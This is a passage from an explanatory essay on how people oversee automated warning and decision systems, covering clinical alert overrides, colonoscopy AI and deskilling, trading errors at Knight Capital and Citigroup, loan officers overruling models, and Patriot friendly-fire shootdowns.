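The clearest sign that people use judgment in dismissing warnings is that they have a relevant reason for dismissing some much more often than others. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians overrode 60 percent of the alerts when the patient had taken such drugs before but, by the published counts, only about 4 percent when the patient had not. Pure habit would not produce so large a difference. Overrides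 also did not become more common over time, staying between 34 and 40 percent a year from 2020 to 2024. The clinicians may still have been wrong in some cases, since a patient who tolerated one course of a drug can come to harm from another.

Some alerts go to people who can't act on them. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts physicians to verify a new patient's medications if they open the medication list before the pharmacists have finished with it. Physicians would be sensible to dismiss this alert, but doing so also gives them practice in dismissing others.

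People may also ignore correct warnings out of habit, but this is harder to prove. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that repeated false alarms make overriding automatic, so clinicians overlook the true ones. If so, people should keep dismissing warnings even after the trivial ones are removed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examines 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from clinics that had already screened out many unimportant ones, and clinicians still accepted only 40 percent. Reviewers judged about a third of 496 overrides inappropriate, some of which exposed patients to heart damage or sharp falls in blood pressure. However, the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and the records don't show whether they did so out of habit or mistaken judgment.

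Workload may be another reason. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. Busier wards might explain both results.

In algorithm aversion, people reject a machine that is better than the alternative, which makes it different from a reasonable response to poor alarms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with about 2,400 people. In the first, participants used application files to forecast how well business students had done. Some saw a statistical model make 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether their own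 forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. In the four that varied what participants had seen, those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even though 83 percent of those who saw both the model's forecasts and human forecasts had watched the model do better. In the first experiment, seeing the model's errors lowered average confidence in it from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Seeing only their own errors, which were larger on average, lowered people's confidence in themselves less, from 2.70 to 2.47, and that drop could be due to chance.

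Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in human forecasts, so the finding does not amount to a general dislike of algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further experiments in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the aversion may therefore be reluctance to give up control. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, an AI label on wrong advice made little difference, which also counts against a general bias.

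These experiments are only indirect evidence about ignored warnings. The participants were mostly students and online workers making a single all-or-nothing choice between forecasters, and none had to answer a stream of alarms. The evidence that judgment and habit lead people to ignore hospital alerts is more direct.

### Fewer false alarms, more missed cases

Most warning systems calculate a score for each case and alert someone when it passes a threshold. An obvious remedy is to raise the threshold so that there are fewer alarms, but this removes some true alarms along with the false ones because the scores of real and harmless cases overlap. The table uses the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 100 of them real, and assumes that the scores of real and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width.

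| Threshold | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 2 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| High | 60 | 40 | about 100 | 37% |

Moving from the medium to the high threshold removes about 30 false alarms for each additional missed case. If missing a case does more than 30 times as much harm as a wasted check, the medium threshold looks better.

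That comparison assumes that staff act on every alarm. If they act on only half the true alarms at the medium threshold, they find 45 cases. If they act on nine in ten true alarms at the high threshold, because alarms there are right much more often, they find 54. These response rates are invented, but an organisation that has not measured its own cannot know which threshold finds more cases.

Tiered alerts use several thresholds and reserve the strongest interruption for the most serious or most probable cases. Users can click past a soft warning, as a Citigroup trader did in a costly error in 2022. A hard block stops the action, even when the alarm is false and the action is right. A hospital might therefore block only the most dangerous prescriptions, show a soft warning for lesser risks and put the rest on a list.

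In the worked example, alerts for the 160 or so cases above the high threshold would interrupt someone immediately, and the other 920 or so that pass the medium threshold would go on a list for later review. Only about 3 percent of that list would be real cases. If staff stopped reading it, the hospital would again miss 40 cases, so tiering works best when the lower tier is quick to check. The 2026 review of alert fatigue reports that tiered alerts have proved feasible only in single-site studies. A simpler measure is to silence repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues calculated that doing so for eight hours would cut sepsis alerts substantially, but the share that were real would remain low.

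Reducing both false alarms and missed cases requires a better model or better information. The second Epic model produced fewer of both than the first. Redhead thinks banks struggle because each looks for suspicious patterns only in its own data, while launderers can move money through several banks. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, tested monitoring on pooled data from 29 simulated institutions in six countries. BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that pooling the data detected three times as much money laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80 percent. The transactions were synthetic and the researchers had planted the laundering patterns, so real banks may see a smaller gain.

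## Do people lose skill when a machine does the routine work?

People can catch a machine's mistake only if they could have done at least part of the task without it. The experiments above tested people on a few cases, so they cannot show how years of working with the machine affect that ability. Deskilling means losing an ability because a machine now does the work that used to maintain it.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation could erode operators' skill. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argues that engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so they need more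 skill than normal, but after months of watching they are out of practice.

In a control room, she writes, an experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target in both directions. Operators who have lost their timing may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Diagnosis suffers too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

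Bainbridge also points out that someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency may act badly even with every skill intact, because they have no time to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do this.

Her paper is a short argument that draws on a few studies of operators, and it does not measure how fast skills fade. The argument applies most directly to people who mostly supervise, such as the crews of Patriot air defence batteries, or who see only the cases that software passes on to them. It applies less directly to a radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's opinion, because the radiologist is still practising.

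### The colonoscopy studies

The most direct medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors' performance is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems mark suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some dates. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each centre to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unassisted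 detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

All four centres adopted the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload rather than the AI might be responsible. Hurried doctors might inspect the bowel for less time, but the researchers had no data on how long inspections took. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, as one would expect if their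 autumn rates had been unusually high by chance.

The results of the examinations with AI are also hard to explain by lost skill alone. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of these examinations, less often than without AI a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the doctors had become so inattentive that the software could not make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose an ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software, which would be a change in effort more than in skill.

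A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the table's figures can be compared within a row but not between countries.

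| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but this is mostly because those with high detection rates from the start did most of the later examinations. The small drop among the experienced doctors could easily be chance, but the confidence interval also includes a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it much.

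Pedersen and colleagues propose that timing explains the difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. On this view, the effect is temporary and more like a lapse in attention than a loss of skill.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes that explanation less convincing. It followed a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. For three years, the centre's doctors worked both with and without the software, much as the Polish doctors did, and their unassisted detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. In its February 2026 *Reply to Henry and East*, the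 Japanese team wrote that the studies differ too much in length, participants and method to settle the matter.

A larger American study had the control group that the Polish one lacked, but it measured how having the software affected detection, not how it affected doctors' unaided skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) reports on veterans' hospitals that received the software in random order. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the 42 sites that had the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the 97 still without it. So patients can benefit while the software is available, whatever happens to doctors' unaided skill. The researchers say the effect on that skill is still undetermined.

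The Polish result is a reasonable warning, but nobody has reproduced it in a study that rules out the other explanations. If it is correct, it complicates trials in which the same doctors work with and without AI, because their unassisted performance may already have declined. In Poland, the software appeared to raise the rate by about three percentage points over unassisted examinations in the same months, but both rates were lower than the doctors' rate before the software was introduced.

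### Flying by hand

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board (AeroSafety World, 2012). The French accident investigation bureau, BEA, published the official account in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on Air France 447. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall or made the inputs that could have ended it.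 The BEA's list of causes, quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), includes "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path."

Much of this matches Bainbridge's argument. The automation flew the aircraft in normal conditions and, when conditions became abnormal, handed control to pilots who had seconds to work out what was happening. But the accident is poor evidence for deskilling in the strict sense of losing a skill, because the copilots may never have had the skill they needed. The BEA found that they had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

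Regulators responded by asking airlines to give pilots more practice. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to promote flying by hand when appropriate. EASA (2013), the European regulator, reminded airlines to have pilots practise manual flying in regular simulator training and, where appropriate, on ordinary flights. This advice was not binding, and airlines' policies still differed widely, according to a revised version of the EASA bulletin. Some required full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. In a later alert, the FAA asked airlines to write manual flying into their policies, training and proficiency checks.

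According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the FAA suggested that pilots practice manual flying on ordinary flights when workload is low and they are outside the zone where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. That zone generally runs from 29,000 to 41,000 feet. Flight 447 was cruising in that zone, so a crew that followed the advice would still have had to learn high-altitude handling in a simulator.

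The FAA's figures show that handling errors increased, but not that automation caused the increase. A NASA study, *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they could mostly still control the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. FAA training material cites the study as evidence that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced." The researchers had no earlier test of the same pilots for comparison, so they inferred the erosion rather than observing it. Still, the finding is relevant to decision support because doctors and intelligence analysts depend far more on noticing and diagnosing problems than on manual skill.

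### Skills that people never learn

Losing a skill and never learning it call for different responses. A doctor or pilot who is out of practice can take a refresher course, but someone who trained with the machine from the start may need to be taught the skill for the first time. A failure to learn the skill can also stay hidden for years. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

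The one direct comparison among the colonoscopy studies does not support this worry. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) looked back at six new endoscopists, three trained with AI and three without. In their first 1,000 examinations after training, all done without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5 percent of patients, compared with 30.3 percent for the others. The AI-trained group also seem to have inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, although inspection time was missing for more than a third of examinations. The researchers suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look carefully.

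The study covers 6,000 patients but only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to their training. One unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference. More importantly, the AI did not take work away from the trainees. Each still had to carry out at least 500 supervised examinations, during which the software flagged things to look at.

Some proposals would automate the dull work of junior intelligence analysts, but Bellotti reports the argument that senior analysts owe their judgment to having done it. Junior analysts label images and enter data, senior analysts build a larger picture from the results, and analysts at each higher level have worked at the level below. If AI did the labelling, she argues, agencies would lose that expertise and make more dangerous mistakes.

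Bellotti supports this claim with interviews and gives no data on analysts' performance. The interviews are good evidence of how analysts' careers work, but weaker on what made them good at their jobs. Everyone who reached the top had done the labelling, but so had some colleagues who never developed much judgment. Senior analysts may also owe their skill to mentoring or knowledge of a region, or they may have been promoted because they were the most able.

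Bainbridge's account, in which people learn from practice and from feedback on the results, gives a reason to take the claim seriously but also suggests where it might fail. If the account is right, labelling should build junior analysts' judgment when someone tells them which labels were wrong. An analyst who labels thousands of images and never finds out might learn what ordinary activity looks like but not how to interpret an ambiguous case. Automating the labelling would therefore lose less skill where analysts get no feedback.

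An intelligence agency could test this by having some new analysts label images by hand while others work from AI labels. A few years later, it could give both groups the same difficult cases with known answers. Without such a comparison, the agency might not notice a loss of skill for a long time, because analysts who had learned by labeling images by hand would still be making the senior judgments.

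## What has finance learned about automated errors that spread faster than people can react?

Even a fully skilled person can catch a machine's mistake only if there is time to act, and in financial markets there often isn't. Trading systems can send millions of orders in under an hour, so an error may cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone works out what is wrong.

Regulators have documented three such events in detail. The main systems in all three followed programmers' rules and did not learn from data. Unlike decision-support systems, they also traded without human approval for each order. The events are therefore good evidence about how organisations cope when a machine acts faster than its operators, though only weak evidence about how AI goes wrong.

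### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

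The company's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb, because it also rises when short-term traders pass contracts among themselves. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale. They also found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In this account, the programs all worked as their designers intended, and the harm came from their combined effect.

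In 13 minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1 percent of the level at the start of the day. The price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, according to testimony from CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-minis trade. An automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices steadied and began to rise.

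The five-second pause gave buy orders time to arrive. No one had to diagnose the problem or decide to stop, and five seconds would have been too short for either. The timing makes it likely that the pause ended the fall, though a single event can't prove it.

The pause covered only one market, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares, but according to CME Group, orders moved to other exchanges, where shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent. CME had an interest in directing attention to the stock exchanges, but the joint report also says that shares fell after the E-mini had begun to recover.

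### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an error at the American broker Knight Capital lasted 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a software update. A technician copied new code to seven of the eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges, but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched it on. In 2005, Knight had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was filled, without retesting the function.

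Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, while the loss could still be prevented, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Reading them had never been anyone's job, so the problem was different from alert fatigue.

When the market opened, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and sent millions of orders in response. Senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. The account also mixed holdings from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

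Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had made 4 million trades. Knight lost about $10 million for every minute the system ran, so disconnecting it before looking for the cause would have cost far less. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

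### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On a UK bank holiday in May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but created an order worth $444 billion by typing 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. A data feed was down, so the software used minus 1 as the price of each unit. The field the trader checked therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right, although other fields showed the true total.

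At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings together, and chose to override them without reading the full list. One warning concerned the basket's total value but gave no figure because of the missing data. A final window did show the total, by then about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK."

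The total had fallen because 65 of the 711 warnings were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks. These blocks stopped more than half the order by value, even though the trader had noticed nothing wrong. The FCA's figures show that later controls stopped more of it.

| Stage | Share orders still live | Value |
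|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading system | 284 | $189 billion |
| Never suspended during trading | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks let so much through because they applied to each stock separately. The limit of $2 billion per stock was more than 30 times the value of the entire basket the trader had intended to sell. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same block in London would have stopped the entire order.

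The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, about 14 minutes after it began to execute. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. One European index had fallen by just over 4 percent within five minutes. The damage could have been much worse, but other controls had suspended most of the orders, and the trading program was spreading the sale over the whole day, which gave the trader time to cancel it.

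Cancelling the order also depended on one person. At 9:07, the trader looked at a separate risk screen, where a second calculation of the bank's position showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet in favour of them. The team that usually monitored such orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Its staff were phoning other desks and checking the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

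The case is strong evidence that people can dismiss a soft warning about an enormous error. It does not show how often such warnings work, because regulators do not report on typing errors that traders correct in time.

### What the safeguards assume

A pre-trade limit rejects an order before it reaches the market, as Citigroup's hard blocks did. Whoever sets it must know in advance what a wrong order looks like and keep the limit up to date. One Citigroup control suspended trading in a share when its price moved by 5 percent. Staff raised the threshold to 15 percent in the volatile markets of March 2020 and did not review it until after the error, more than two years later. The bank then restored the 5 percent threshold, cut the limit for a single share to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit for baskets. Limits also depend on data, so designers have to decide whether an order should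 go ahead when the software cannot calculate its value.

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, made pre-trade controls compulsory for brokers. The controls must block orders that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be errors or duplicates, and the chief executive must certify them every year. The rule was in force when Knight's system failed, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the company met it after listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the software that sent out orders malfunctioned. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a system traded on test data, but had fixed only the faults behind that loss. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. The rule depends on firms finding gaps in their own controls, and Knight had failed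 to do this even after the 2011 loss.

A kill switch stops a trading system from sending orders and may also cancel those still waiting. Knight had automatic switches that shut down some trading strategies when they passed a profit-and-loss limit, but it had none for the system that failed. A manual switch is useful only if someone recognises the emergency, knows which system to stop and has the authority to stop it. Knight's staff could see the firm's holdings growing but not where they came from, so they might have had to disconnect several healthy systems to be sure of stopping the faulty one.

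A trading pause halts a market regardless of who is at fault. Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares after large price moves. An advisory committee to the two regulators later left the five-second pause largely unchanged but told derivatives exchanges to examine their pre-trade safeguards, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Other pauses cover the whole stock market, and on four days in March 2020 trading in all American shares stopped for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7 percent. A pause works only if buyers return after they have had time to think and if trading cannot move elsewhere in the meantime, as trading in Accenture did.

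All these safeguards rest on the assumption that stopping is safe. In finance it usually is, since most investors can wait 15 minutes and exchanges can cancel the most extreme trades afterwards. But blocking an order can also contribute to a loss. The PRA reports that in May 2018 a Citigroup desk tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the closing price, so that the two orders would offset each other. The exchange rejected both for being too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase, but did not see the rejection of the sale until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

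Stopping both orders would have been harmless, but stopping only one caused harm. This problem is harder for armed forces. A headquarters can often delay a planned strike, but an air defence crew that shuts down its system during a missile attack may be hit.

### When loan officers overrule a model

Lending decisions are slower, so people have time to overrule a model. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) provides the best evidence on whether they should. It reports an experiment with 428 companies that let business customers pay for goods later. A credit-scoring firm gave each company a score and a recommended credit limit for every customer. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the companies could also adjust the limit with a slider if they had information that the model lacked. None of the companies knew about the experiment.

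Companies with the slider departed further from the model's recommendations than companies without it. They shifted credit between customers without lending more overall, and their customers then paid more reliably. Costello and colleagues found that this improvement came only from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. For other customers, the extra discretion had no measurable effect on credit risk, except where lenders were competing for the same customer. In those cases it increased both risk and sales. Those lenders may have judged the risk correctly and accepted it to win sales, a goal the model did not include.

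The experiment followed lending for only three months after the slider's release, and Costello sat on an advisory board of the credit-scoring firm. Many companies without the slider could also depart from the model, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines loan officers who had the final say on applications assessed by AI. A Chinese small-business lender had let AI make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. When a cap on interest rates led the model to reject too many applicants, the lender hired new loan officers to review the model's recommendations. Each officer read the AI's report, spent about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and a colleague, and then decided.

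On loans approved in 2024, the officers' terms earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, slightly less than the 13,377 yuan the researchers estimate the AI's terms would have earned. The officers did better on 52 percent of loans, but their worst decisions cost more than their best ones gained. They added more value when their notes contained information that the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to help repay. They did worse when they came from the same town as the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were working in the last hour on a Friday. In July 2024, the lender began explicitly considering default rates when evaluating officers. After that, personal ties harmed the officers' decisions less, but fatigue and complicated applications harmed them more.

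These are correlations, and the average is easy to misread. The AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of the loans in the sample, but the researchers calculated its profit as if the company had made those loans on the AI's terms. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the size and price of loans than about whether the officers were right to approve them. It also leaves out applicants whom the officers turned down.

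A randomised experiment in car lending gives a clearer comparison of people and machines working separately. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports that an algorithm earned 10.2 percent more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8 percent lower default rates. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The loan officers in Chen's study also added less value when a borrower had debts elsewhere or worked in an industry the officers did not know well.

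Organisations often send difficult cases to people, but these results suggest that this makes sense only for some kinds of difficulty. Costello's lenders improved on the model when the model had little information about a customer and the lenders had more. When a case is difficult because it involves combining a lot of information, the model is likely to do better than a person.

How an employer presents the model's advice may also matter. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. Encouraging people to do this takes little effort, but the questioning itself takes time that Knight's engineers did not have.

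## What went wrong between crews and machines in air defence?

Air defence crews often have even less time to react than trading desks. The best-documented accidents involve two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and most of the detail comes from events in 1988 and 2003. Like the trading systems, both followed programmed rules, so the accidents are weak evidence about the kinds of mistakes particular to machine learning.

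### How Patriot classifies a track

Each object that Patriot's radar detects appears to the crew as a track. The computer classifies a track by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for different threats. Patriot also sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, a procedure called identification friend or foe (IFF). The lack of a reply counts as a sign that the track is hostile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will not reply.

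In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, also called manual mode, an operator must authorise each shot, which keeps a human in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are easier to make. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they needed it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to control each step. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came away confident in the system. Kahn and colleagues (2024), in a comparison of Patriot and Aegis,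 report that by 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. When the pilot began to descend, the aircraft's flight path met the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. There was no reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen.

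The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributory causes. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from around the world, when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

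The crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing.

US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the transponder and finding that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both accounts can be true, but repairing transponders would not have corrected the overly broad criteria or the training.

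The evidence for automation bias is weaker in the Tornado shootdown, an often-cited case, than in the flight-simulator study, where pilots shut down an engine despite normal readings on their panel. The Patriot crew had little information that contradicted the system. They made a commission error, but it is hard to say that they relied on Patriot more than a reasonable person would have with the same information.

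### The American F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The soldiers involved thought they were firing at an Iraqi missile. Accounts differ on what caused the mistake and whether anyone decided to fire.

*Friendly-Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* (Newdick, 2026) describes Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The staff became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile." But two batteries with the same kind of radar and software are likely to make the same mistakes, so the second report was weaker confirmation than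 it seemed.

In Hawley's account, the missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. The first launcher to become ready fired automatically. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker locked on to White's jet.

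The centre violated proper procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status", according to Central Command's summary, quoted in a reposted NBC News report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. That fits Hawley's account. However, a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, found that an operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him."

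How to prevent such an accident depends on which account is correct. If an operator approved the shot, this was a commission error, and better training in questioning the system might have prevented it. If Hawley is right, nobody knowingly decided to fire, and the second look failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the order would set off. Hawley's account deserves some weight because he worked on the Army's response to the accidents and spoke to people who had investigated them, but the public evidence does not settle the question.

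### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending, at least eight successfully, and none caused damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

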